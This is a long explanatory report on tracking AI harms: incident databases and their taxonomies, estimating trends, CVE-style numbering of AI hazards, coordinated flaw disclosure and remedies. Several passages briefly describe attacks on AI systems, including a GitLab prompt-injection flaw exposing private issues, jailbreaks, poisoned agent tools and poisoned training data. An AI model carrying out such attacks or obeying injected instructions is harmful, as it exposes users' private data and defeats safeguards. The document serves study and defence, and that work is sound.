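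The MIT tracker uses a language model to classify incidents. It covered 1,600 incidents by 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. As Mylius explains, the software sends the model two requests for each incident. In response to the first, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns the MIT categories. In response to the second, it rates each harm's severity using only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to wrong ratings. The model also writes a short justification for every decision so that a person can trace errors. In spot checks in 2025, roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

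The June 2026 pilot compared eight models' labels with those the two reviewers settled on after discussing their differences. On severity, domain and cause, several models agreed with these labels at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. On the EU AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less often than chance would predict. The team asked one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to study the errors and propose clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five taxonomies tested.

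That result is encouraging, but the clarifications came from errors on the same ten incidents, so the test could not show whether they would help with others. The team plans to hold back a set of incidents for later checks. The comparison also favoured the models somewhat, because each reviewer was scored against the other, while the models were scored against a consensus from which discussion had presumably removed some slips. A third person might also have agreed with that consensus more than the two reviewers agreed with each other.

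The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the tracker's agreement with experts as comparable to that between two experts. For severity this is a modest standard, because agreement between the reviewers was 0.31. Newer models will probably make fewer reading mistakes, but they cannot settle cases where experts disagree on the right answer. The pilot covered ten kinds of harm, so it gives no figures for the three that the tracker has added.

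A model may also give different answers when it is run again on the same incident. Across three runs on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94% of the time and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 only 69%. With a model as inconsistent as Haiku, rerunning the software could change the totals.

Mengesha and colleagues used an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to find matching incidents. On the overall decision, the model's agreement with people was 0.69 for vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, slightly higher than people's agreement with one another. But on whether the vehicle incidents involved the specified harm, its agreement with people was only 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people. The team treats all these numbers as a rough check because so few raters took part.

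### One taxonomy or several

Sean McGregor, who developed the AI Incident Database, argued in 2021 that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The database therefore has no official taxonomy, and its editors leave each taxonomy to the organisation that contributed it. Incident 72 supports this approach, because Facebook's engineers, a police trainer and a civil-rights lawyer need different things from the record. A single list of categories long enough to serve them all would be slow to apply and probably inconsistent.

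The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) requires a new taxonomy to differ substantially from existing ones and to have definitions clear enough to resolve disputes. It favours contributors who will keep classifying new incidents. Under the policy, categories should ideally also map onto those of other major taxonomies.

Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* that incompatible records cannot be pooled. They compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC's repository and proposed 26 standard fields for describing an incident, plus four about the person submitting it. By their count, only five of the 26 existed in both databases: an identifier, a title, a date, the developer and the deployer. The AI Incident Database had no field for the sector, and AIAAIC had none for the people affected.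 Neither recorded the AI system's version or the incident's severity or cause.

Anyone who wanted to know how often AI had caused network outages would therefore have to reread the reports in both collections. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI Incident Database, because its CSET labels cover sectors and its GMF labels cover causes. But Sidhu and colleagues note that none of the taxonomies it hosts has been applied to every incident.

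Agarwal and Nene also want more than one taxonomy. They propose a specialised one for telecommunications, energy and similar services because, they argue, a general scheme would miss details that matter there. Their objection is stronger against missing and mismatched fields than against having several sets of categories.

Mylius suggests that using language models to reclassify old reports could bring formerly incompatible collections into one structure. As long as a database keeps the original reports, someone can apply any taxonomy to all of them at once, though the classifier will make some errors. No model can recover a fact that nobody wrote down, such as the version number of Facebook's translation software. If databases are to be pooled, it therefore matters more that they collect the same facts, including through any categories built into their report forms, than that they sort them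 in the same way.

### Categories that go out of date

A taxonomy that names specific technologies becomes outdated as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a scheme designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". GMF reduces this problem by letting annotators add labels as they go. Even so, its most common known technologies are visual object detection, image segmentation and convolutional neural networks, and its most common known tasks are autonomous driving and face recognition. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. GMF's counts are therefore a fair guide to how older systems failed, but a poor guide to current failures. The most likely reason is that its annotators have not reached many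 of the newer incidents.

Harm categories tend to last longer because a harm such as an arrest can be classified the same way whatever software contributed to it, but they change too. The MIT domain taxonomy added a subdomain for "multi-agent risks", in which AI systems interact with one another and may collude or set off a chain of failures. This brought the total to 24 subdomains, but the AI Incident Database's description still lists 23. Anyone comparing numbers from the two sources has to check which version of the taxonomy each one used.

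New categories also create false trends. If annotators start using "multi-agent risks" in 2025 and do not go back over earlier incidents, a chart will show none before that year and some afterwards, even if such incidents were happening all along. The tracker's team plans to reclassify the whole database with its new model and instructions. This would avoid the problem but may change figures that people have already quoted.

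Very general categories hardly age. "Before or after deployment" should still make sense in 20 years, but 958 of the 988 incidents on the database's page fall under "after", so the label does little to tell them apart.

### Why a count rises

People mostly want the counts so they can see trends. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 AI risk professionals in industry, government and research, and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms were growing. The tracker appears to show this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that between 2021 and 2025 the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose every year, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell.

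The second of these trends does not mean that AI systems became more reliable. If robustness failures stayed at 50 a year while fraud cases rose from 50 to 150, the failures' share would drop from a half to a quarter with no change in the systems. The number of fraud cases could also rise without the technology becoming more dangerous. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a raw count mixes together people's habits of noticing and reporting incidents, the amount of use, and the harm per use.

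Reporting habits can distort the count at several points. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. The people who run a database then have to find the report and judge that it falls within scope. A shocking answer from an American chatbot passes through all these stages easily, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never be counted.

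A few volunteers also have a large influence on the counts. By the time of the study, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database. If one or two of the most active became interested in deepfakes, the annual figures could change noticeably.

Raw totals from the OECD's monitor can be misleading. The monitor groups news articles within a rolling window of four days, so later coverage of the same event can become a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles about the problem, they had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

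### Separating use from harm

Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework that borrows from epidemiology, where researchers also have to work with patchy reports and populations of unknown size. After defining the question precisely, an analyst estimates total harm and total use separately for two periods. The analyst uses directly measured figures if they exist, and otherwise combines partial sources, such as surveys and company statements, or asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. An incident database mainly provides a lower bound, since actual harm is unlikely to be less than what it records.

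Dividing harm by use gives harm per use. The direction of each trend then determines the class:

| | Harm per use rises | Harm per use falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Use rises** | Escalating: calls for an urgent response | Mitigating: safeguards may be working, so keep watching |
| **Use falls** | Concentrating: fewer people face worse outcomes and need targeted protection | Receding: may need nothing new |

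A fifth class, "unclassifiable", covers cases in which the evidence does not establish one of the directions.

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, 1,000 of those conversations cause harm, and one harm in ten is recorded in a database. The database shows 100 incidents, and the actual rate is 100 harms per million conversations. The next year, the database shows 200 incidents, but people hold 40 million conversations. If one harm in ten is still recorded, there were 2,000 harms, or 50 per million conversations. The trend is "mitigating" because harm per conversation has halved, even though twice as many people were harmed.

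This conclusion holds only if reporting habits stayed the same. The table holds the 200 reports and 40 million conversations fixed and varies the share of harms that reach the database in the second year.

| Share reaching the database | Actual harms | Harms per million conversations | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1,000 | 25 | Mitigating |
| 1 in 10, as before | 2,000 | 50 | Mitigating |
| 1 in 20 | 4,000 | 100 | Unclassifiable, because the rate is flat |
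| 1 in 40 | 8,000 | 200 | Escalating |

The same doubling in reports could therefore come from a chatbot that became four times safer per conversation or from one that became twice as dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues assume that biases are stable and so cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. This assumption is reasonable if newspapers cover a harm steadily, but doubtful if the harm has just become a scandal.

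The analyst attaches an uncertainty factor to each estimate. A factor of two means the true value very probably lies between half the estimate and double it. A program then draws many random values from these ranges and classifies each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat. The output is a set of weights, such as 60% mitigating and 10% escalating. The framework has no formal rule for choosing the factors, so the decimals in its results look more exact than they are.

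### The framework applied to five harms

For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that rate to their estimate of all American chatbot users to estimate roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's published test results to estimate how often the chatbot replied badly. They put the share of bad replies at about 60% until July 2025, falling to about 8% by the end of that year. This gave 2.4 million bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

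Use tripled while bad replies rose by about 70%, and the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The framework classed the trend as "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

The fall in harm per use is OpenAI's own test result extended to every other company, because the team multiplied its estimate of conversations by OpenAI's failure rates. OpenAI measured those rates on conversations it described as challenging, so the totals in the millions may well be too high. The figures also don't show that apps offering companion characters improved. These apps are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. The team acknowledges that the average may hide such differences and suggests separate studies of teenagers and of character platforms.

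The evidence on autonomous vehicles is much firmer, because American law requires companies to report crashes. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose faster, from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The weight for "mitigating" was 91%. The 2025 mileage is still an extrapolation, based partly on milestones that the robotaxi company Waymo chose to publicise.

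The other three cases ended as "unclassifiable". For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, one industry data set showed breaches falling from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. The fall probably came from changes in who supplied the data. Nobody knows how many attacks are attempted, because attackers do not announce them and firms have little reason to publicise failed ones.

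Deepfake investment scams raise the same difficulty. Complaints to the FBI about all kinds of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but older surveys suggest that only around 5% of fraud victims complain to an official body or consumer organisation. Scam attempts may have grown faster than losses, which would make the trend "mitigating", but the team did not think the evidence was strong enough to call it that.

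Campaigners have documented only a few wrongful arrests a year that followed a mistaken face match, and no one systematically counts the face recognition searches that state and local police run. Requiring police forces to publish the number of searches would provide an estimate of how often the technology is used. Estimating harm would still require another source, because the number of searches would not reveal wrongful arrests that never reached a court or a newspaper.

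## Why a single hazard is hard to track

Trends in AI harm are hard to measure partly because nobody can be sure whether two reports describe the same hazard. Software security deals with this by giving each vulnerability a CVE number. That system is hard to copy for AI because many AI hazards lack the features that make a number useful.

### What a tracking number needs

CVE-2024-3303 identifies a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue, a confidential entry in a project's task list. The record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the affected versions as 16.0 up to, but not including, 17.6.5, along with early releases of 17.7 and 17.8. A company running version 17.6.4 can therefore tell that it has the flaw and which version to install.

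This works because the flaw belongs to a numbered software release that stays the same and that anyone can examine. People also have a list of affected versions, a test for whether a second report concerns the same flaw, and someone with the authority to assign the flaw a number.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) set out how flaws are numbered. Two flaws normally get separate numbers if a developer could fix one without fixing the other. Each record must name at least one affected product. The supplier usually has the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, a higher body in the programme decides whether the flaw qualifies and, if it does, has another organisation assign the number.

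The table compares the GitLab flaw with the missing crisis banner in ChatGPT Health.

| What a number needs | GitLab flaw | Missing banner |
|---|---|---|
| A stable object | A numbered release | A hosted chatbot that OpenAI continuously updates |
| A test for "the same one again" | Would one fix remove both faults? | The same test, but outsiders do not know whether the banner's failures have one cause or several |
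| A list of affected versions | Yes | No, because users cannot see which version answered them |
| Someone with authority to assign it | A CVE numbering authority | Nobody |

### Faults that come and go

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a harmful answer once and a safe one the next time. If a prompt produces a harmful answer in 5% of attempts, a developer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no harmful answers (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The developer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. An honest developer could easily dismiss a correct report after a few tries, so the reporter needs to give the number of attempts and harmful answers as well as an example.

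Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, add that people expect AI systems to make some mistakes. One email missed by a spam filter reveals little, and even thousands may require only new training data. A simple method for getting any email past the filter is a much more useful finding. Some outputs, however, are unacceptable even once. Somebody therefore has to decide whether to assign an identifying number to a single answer, a failure rate or a method of causing failures.

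A hazard is harder to track in a hosted model. Cattell and colleagues point out that users cannot see when the version changes, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a fault after it is repaired. The hazard could still be given an identifying number, since the CVE Program has a tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services. But the record would have to rely on dates and saved conversations, and outsiders could not check it against the old version.

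### Harmful to whom, and when

Ideas of what is harmful also differ between groups and change over time. Sidhpurwala and colleagues say that models that work in many languages add to the difficulty. A reviewer who reads only English may miss an insult in Tamil, and a literal translation may not show why it is offensive.

Standards change in computer security too. Under the CVE rules, new vulnerabilities can arise because computers have become fast enough to break an old form of encryption, or because people no longer accept sending data unencrypted. But those changes apply almost everywhere, whereas an image may stay acceptable in one country and offensive in another. A hazard record would therefore need to state who considered the output harmful, in what setting and on what date.

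The CVE programme can mark a record as "disputed" and include an explanation. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should rule on permanently disputed records, while others preferred to keep both sides on the record and let readers decide. For hazards that depend on culture, keeping both sides seems better, because a ruling would not make the offended group and the developer agree.

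### Copies and applications

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on extra data to suit a particular purpose. A fine-tuned copy may keep a hazard from the original, lose it, or show it only in certain conversations, and testers have to check each copy to find out. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, held more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025, and that more than half of its repositories had incomplete documentation.

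The CVE rules do not settle how many numbers fine-tuned copies of a model should get. Products that share vulnerable code share a number, but if the organisation assigning numbers is unsure whether they share the code, it should give them different numbers. If it is unsure whether two faults can be fixed separately, however, it should use one number for both. Both doubts arise with fine-tuned copies, because each copy starts with the original's weights (the values a model learns in training) and further training changes some of them. Someone applying the rules to 100 copies could therefore argue for one number or for 100.

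It would probably be most useful to give each hazard one number, with a separate status for each copy of the AI system. A hospital using a copy would then see that the original had a known hazard, and whether anyone had tested the hospital's own version for it.

Other hazards arise only in one application. Cattell and colleagues note that prompt injection may matter little in a basic chatbot but a great deal in one that can open a user's email or calendar. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a model can generate unsafe images but the application built on it never uses it to make images. A record that named only the model would falsely alarm that application's users, and a record that named only one application would fail to warn others who use the model differently.

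A useful list of affected versions would have to identify the model, the developer's instructions to it, the filters around it, the tools it can use and what it is used for, because changing any of these could create or remove the hazard.

### What the CVE programme accepts for AI

The CVE programme can cover flaws in AI systems. Its rules forbid numbering authorities from deciding whether to assign an identifier based only on the type of technology. The flaw must be a security vulnerability, which includes conditions that allow a breach of a security policy. The GitLab flaw qualifies because an attacker could use it to read private data.

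The rules also advise against counting a way around a detection system as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect the pattern that got past it. This would probably exclude many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules.

The CVE Program set up a working group on AI in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran. In January 2025 the programme reported that the group was still clarifying terminology and working out when to assign numbers (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft covered prompt injection and faults in the software that loads model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

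*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by the AI chip and software maker NVIDIA, takes a similar position. It compares a model to a database behind a badly built website. An attacker may extract secrets by sending clever queries, but the database is working as designed and the flaw is in the website that let the queries through. NVIDIA would assign a CVE number to a model only if its failure broke a security guarantee and the number would help users repair that particular model. It considers deliberately poisoned training data the one case that may qualify, because it produces a specific set of weights that people can track.

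The argument is convincing for general weaknesses but weaker for specific faults. A number for "attackers can jailbreak this model" would apply to nearly every model, and nobody could act on it. The missing banner involves one product, a known trigger and a result anyone can recognise, so a number could help people check whether OpenAI had fixed it. The fault fails NVIDIA's test only because it involves no security guarantee. That is a good reason to keep it out of a security catalogue, but it still needs to be tracked somewhere.

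Large AI companies now assign CVE numbers themselves. The policy OpenAI (2025) published in November covers security flaws in its products but excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with model behaviour. OpenAI asks people to report those through separate channels, and the policy offers no number for them. OpenAI will also generally not reserve a number for a fault on its own servers. The policy would exclude the missing banner as a safety problem, and probably also as a server-side fault.

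Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026. Its authority covers vulnerabilities in software and services, including open-source projects it maintains.

In 2026 the CVE Program was mostly concerned with AI as a tool for finding software bugs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its only sponsor, expected AI to make the number of reports grow faster, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. More than 700 people registered for a forum the programme held that July. Participants discussed duplicates, false positives and overworked open-source maintainers, but reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme (CVE Program, 2026). An organisation under that pressure seems unlikely to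 start tracking hazards such as biased hiring tools and bad medical advice as well.

Some companies want the CVE programme to cover more of AI. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards within CVE and similar frameworks. The programme's rules leave some room for this, because it must consider updating them if a consensus forms around a new kind of "vulnerability-like" issue. But Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and its proposal concerns security. Even if the programme adopted the proposal, hazards that involve no attacker would still need a different system.

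### What AVID and MITRE ATLAS record

Two existing registers partly fill the gap. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) assesses open-source models, according to Cattell and colleagues, and Zafran describes its taxonomy of failures at different stages of development. This makes AVID closer to a register of hazards than the CVE list is, but a register of open models would not include a fault in a closed product such as ChatGPT Health.

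MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. By February 2026 it had 84 techniques grouped under 16 broader tactics, according to Last Week in AI. One newer technique is "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool", in which an attacker offers a malicious tool for AI agents to use. Each entry describes a method that might work against many products, so it is more like a CWE class than a CVE number. A security team can use ATLAS to decide what to test, but cannot look up whether version 3 of a particular chatbot has a fault. The missing banner does not fit naturally in ATLAS because it did not involve an attack.

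In 2024 Cattell and colleagues observed that AVID, ATLAS and the AI Incident Database all lacked features for coordinated disclosure and a way for developers to respond to a claim. An entry could therefore be useful to researchers even if the developer had not confirmed it or agreed to fix anything.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure to provide these missing steps. Their definition of a flaw is the one that Red Hat later used for a hazard. The process works as follows:

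1. The developer publishes a card for the whole system, including any filters. The card states what the system is for, makes measurable promises and lists known problems that the developer will not fix in the next year.
2. A reporter submits prompts and the outputs they produced, and explains how these contradict the card. One example is enough to start.
3. The developer checks whether the examples show what the reporter claims. If they do not, the developer rejects the report on technical grounds.
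4. The developer then decides whether the behaviour is in scope and breaks a promise. It can ask for more data, or reject the report if the sample is statistically flawed.
5. The reporter can appeal against any rejection to an independent panel, which may ask the developer for its own data.
6. If the report succeeds, the developer keeps the examples and runs them again from time to time, because a later version may bring the flaw back.

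The panel matters because the developer often holds the only data that could settle the dispute. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Facebook's moderation system, which applies a complicated rulebook to billions of people. A reporter could collect mistakes that look damning but fall within the normal error rate. Facebook could also reject a valid complaint by citing statistics that nobody else can check. The panel could examine confidential figures without publishing them.

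The developer still writes the card, so it could try to leave the model's worst problems out of scope. A "common use" clause partly prevents this. Once enough people use a general-purpose model for something, the developer has to add that use to the card and accept reports about it. If millions of people asked a chatbot for medical advice, the developer could not dismiss every medical complaint by calling the chatbot a writing assistant. The panel can also recommend publishing a harmful fault that is still out of scope.

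The proposal does not set a threshold for common use, and often only the developer would know how many people use its model for a given purpose. An outside body would probably need the developer's usage figures to apply the clause fairly.

### A number from a neutral committee

Sidhpurwala and colleagues built on this process in 2024. They proposed that a central, neutral committee track the hazards and assign each confirmed one a Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE) number. Cattell and colleagues had already used this term.

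A reporter would first approach the model's maker. If the maker accepted the report, it would ask the committee for a number. If the maker refused, the reporter could go to a panel like the one in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. A successful report would go into a public database, and the maker would issue a safety advisory that pointed to it. Makers and distributors could also request numbers for hazards they found themselves.

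This would solve the problem of authority, and everyone could refer to a hazard by the same number. The paper also suggests a format for recording which products a hazard affects, called HEX (Hazards Exposure eXchange). A record might list a product as affected, unaffected, fixed or under investigation, and give a reason such as "guardrails in place" or "tuned out". "Tuned out" would suit a fine-tuned copy whose extra training had removed the hazard. HEX is only a sketch and, according to the paper, needs more research.

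However, the paper offers no equivalent of the CVE test of whether faults can be fixed separately, so the committee would still have to decide whether two chatbots that drop a crisis message under different conditions have one hazard or two. Later cases would probably follow the committee's early decisions.

The paper also suggests that the committee and the panel share expertise at first. This would make them easier to set up, but members might hesitate to rule against a company whose cooperation the committee needed. The paper recommends that both bodies be neutral or have good representation from vendors and reporters.

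### Numbers that developers assign themselves

By September 2025 there was still no central committee to number hazards, so Sidhpurwala and colleagues proposed that developers assign the numbers in the meantime. An identifier such as ASH-2025-0023 combines the abbreviation for "AI Safety Hazard", the year of discovery and a running number. Developers would list these identifiers in a system card, along with the fixes made in each version.

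The paper gives the example of an invented health chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice when users frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The safety team assigns the hazard the number ASH-2025-0142, makes a separate safety filter more sensitive to celebrity names, and instructs the chatbot to refer such questions to a medical professional. It then publishes version 1.3 of the system card, which names the hazard and describes the changes. A clinic using the chatbot could see what had gone wrong and whether it needed to update.

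The paper calls self-assignment "not an ideal solution" and warns of confusion, overlapping numbers and misinformation about hazards and their fixes. Overlaps are likely because the format omits the developer's name, so two companies could each use ASH-2025-0001 for unrelated hazards. Adding the name would prevent that, but six companies could still give six numbers to one hazard in a model they all use.

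The team in the example gives the celebrity trick a new number, even though it considers the trick a new variant of a known hazard. Another company might reasonably have kept the old number, and then nobody could compare the two companies by how many numbers each had assigned.

Suppliers also assign many CVE numbers to their own products, so self-assignment can work. It works for CVE because the suppliers follow common rules, each has a defined area of responsibility, and a higher body can step in if one refuses. ASH numbers have none of these safeguards so far. The paper argues that they are still better than no numbers. This seems right for the customers of a single company, but if a developer denied that a hazard existed, the person who reported it would have no one to appeal to.

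There is little public evidence of adoption. Cattell and colleagues planned to try Coordinated Flaw Disclosure at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference, with real reports, developers' responses and an independent panel. Such a trial can test whether the steps are practical, but not whether companies would follow them when a report threatened their sales. Red Hat has published sample code for producing system cards. Companies may use ASH numbers in internal records that outsiders don't see.

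### A disputed report

Suppose a developer promises in a model card that fewer than 1% of the model's answers are harmful. A reporter sends the model 400 prompts and receives 12 harmful answers, or 3%. The developer rejects the report, and the reporter appeals to a panel. The panel takes an unbiased sample of 2,000 prompts from everyday use and finds 18 harmful answers, or 0.9%.

Any sample may differ from the true rate by chance. A common way to estimate the range of uncertainty is:

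rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of prompts)

The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 1.3% to 4.7% for the reporter and 0.5% to 1.3% for the panel. Across many repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

The reporter's entire range is above 1%, which suggests that the developer broke its promise only if the prompts are a random sample of the use that the promise covers. The formula allows only for chance, and people looking for faults naturally choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble.

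The two results could come from a model that behaved the same way both times. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 4.5% of medical prompts and 0.5% of all others, and medical prompts make up a tenth of everyday use.

| | Medical prompts | Other prompts | Harmful answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 250, about 11 harmful | 150, about 1 harmful | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| Panel | 200, 9 harmful | 1,800, 9 harmful | 18 of 2,000 (0.9%) |

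The reporter's figure is higher because medical prompts make up more than 60% of the sample. Testing 4,000 prompts in the same proportions would narrow the range of uncertainty, but the estimate would still be about 3%.

The panel's result does not prove that the developer kept its promise either, because its range extends to 1.3%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, a sample of 2,000 would contain 18 or fewer harmful answers about 38% of the time. Even with a true rate of 1.2%, this would happen about one time in eight. If the observed rate stayed at 0.9%, the panel would need about 34,000 prompts to bring the top of the range down to 1%. Having people judge that many answers would be expensive.

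The verdict also depends on what the judges consider harmful. If a stricter group counted three more of the panel's answers as harmful, the total would be 21, or 1.05%. The card would need to define harm clearly enough for two groups of judges to reach nearly the same total.

The promise should also specify which use it covers. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a malware detector with promised error rates on each customer's accumulated data, provided the customer has more than 100 devices. "Fewer than 1% of answers" could apply to all users together or to each group of users, so a model could meet the promise on average and still fail badly for people asking about their health.

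The panel should reject the claim that the reporter has shown an overall rate above 1%, but it should not certify that the rate is below 1%. It could also examine the medical prompts in its sample separately. Nine of the 200 drew harmful answers, a rate of 4.5% (range about 1.6% to 7.4%), so the reporter has probably found a real hazard even though the promise about the average may be true. The most useful response would be to assign that narrower hazard a number and have the developer add a separate rate for medical prompts to the card.

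## What counts as fixing a hazard

A software patch usually removes a defect from known versions of a program. A company that upgrades to GitLab 17.6.5 no longer has the flaw CVE-2024-3303, and can confirm this by checking the version number. AI developers can rarely make such a definite repair, because harmful behaviour seldom comes from one piece of code they could correct. They usually make the behaviour less likely, or keep it away from the people it could hurt.

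### Six remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | How it can fail or come undone | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | The standing text that the model receives before each conversation | The model sometimes ignores the text, or a new model follows it less closely | Tests with many wordings, repeated after each change to the text or model |
| Added filter | A separate program that blocks harmful messages | New wordings get past it, or someone loosens it | The shares of harmful and harmless messages it blocks, measured on new examples |
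| Retraining | The model's weights | The behaviour returns under other wordings or after later training, and old copies stay in use | Tests on new examples, including tests for new faults |
| Restricted access | Who may use the system, or for what | People get round the restriction, or the developer lifts it too early | Attempts to get in, and a test of the hazard before access returns |
| Withdrawal | Whether the system is available | People keep downloaded copies, or the developer relaunches it | Checks that the service has stopped and that nobody still runs copies |
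| Redress | The position of the people harmed | It reaches only those who complain | Payments or corrections that reach those harmed, which reveal nothing about the hazard |

Changing an AI system's instructions takes little effort but is an unreliable fix. Red Hat's customer assistant, Ask Red Hat, has instructions to answer only questions about Red Hat. According to Red Hat's *AI System Card* (2026), which prints the instructions in full, the assistant may sometimes answer off-topic questions anyway.

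Retraining changes the model itself, but it may not remove the hazard either. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses models that contain too much knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The knowledge comes from training data too large to clean completely. A developer can train the model on human ratings of its answers, but some users will still get harmful answers out of it, so the developer adds further safeguards. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

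Some remedies change the product around the model. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely accused of killing two of his sons. ChatGPT later began searching current news articles for information. Searching may produce a correct answer, but the model might still repeat the accusation when it does not search.

Restrictions and withdrawals are often temporary. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a breach exposed conversations and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it that spring after correcting several of the violations. In January 2023, after correcting more than half of its AI-written stories, the news site CNET told staff it would stop using AI to write articles. By February it was reportedly preparing to use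 the tool again.

A company can also promise a repair without compensating the person harmed. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline said it would update the chatbot but refused him a refund. A tribunal later ordered it to pay him about C$812.

### How much testing is enough

Suppose OpenAI changes ChatGPT Health, and the researchers resend the 16 messages about suicidal thoughts that had included normal blood results. If all 16 replies now include the crisis banner, the fault has clearly become rarer. However, the banner could still be missing from up to about 17% of replies to such messages (the 95% upper limit), because a system that shows the banner 83% of the time has about a 5% chance of showing it 16 times in a row (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). The researchers would need about 300 replies without a failure to bring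 the limit down to 1%.

Even 300 correct replies would cover only messages like those 16. If OpenAI had trained the model on the published stories, the model might pass on those and fail on a story that mentions a normal heart scan instead. So the researchers would need to test some new stories as well as the old ones, and keep the question format the same, since changing the format can alter the failure rate by itself.

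A filter also needs a test for false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 health answers are dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of these but also blocks 2% of the harmless answers. It stops 900 dangerous answers, lets 100 through and blocks 1,980 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of the blocked answers are harmless. If users complain and the developer loosens the filter, more dangerous answers will get through even though the model hasn't changed.

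### What organisations do after an incident

Popchanovska and colleagues studied 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, using one news article for each. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, list the responses each article reported. The model found none in 2,803 entries, because the article either mentioned no response or did not describe an AI incident. A formatting error removed nine more, leaving 6,893 entries.

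Popchanovska and colleagues started from a taxonomy by MIT researchers, who had collected 831 recommended safety measures from 13 frameworks. The taxonomy has four categories: governance, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. Many real responses did not fit, so the team added four more, for a total of eight categories and 32 subcategories. GPT-5-mini then gave each entry up to five subcategory labels.

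The table gives the share of classified entries with at least one label from each new category. The ranges cover the three databases.

| New category | Example | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Disabling a chatbot feature | 19.5–25.2% |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | A lawsuit or a regulator's order | 33.5–44.6% |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation, or removal from an app store | 12.6–15.8% |
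| Avoidance and denial | Publicly rejecting responsibility | 3.3–4.4% |

The most common subcategory was "incident investigation" (30.1–42.8% of entries), which may lead to a repair but does not itself fix the hazard. Only about a fifth to a quarter of entries involved a restriction on the system or its use.

These figures don't show how often companies fix hazards. Companies seldom announce retraining or changes to their monitoring, whereas lawsuits and fines make news. The team used the first article linked to each incident, which may have been written before anyone had time to fix anything. The team also counted promises as responses without checking whether companies kept them. Journalists rarely report a company's silence, so avoidance is probably more common than the table suggests.

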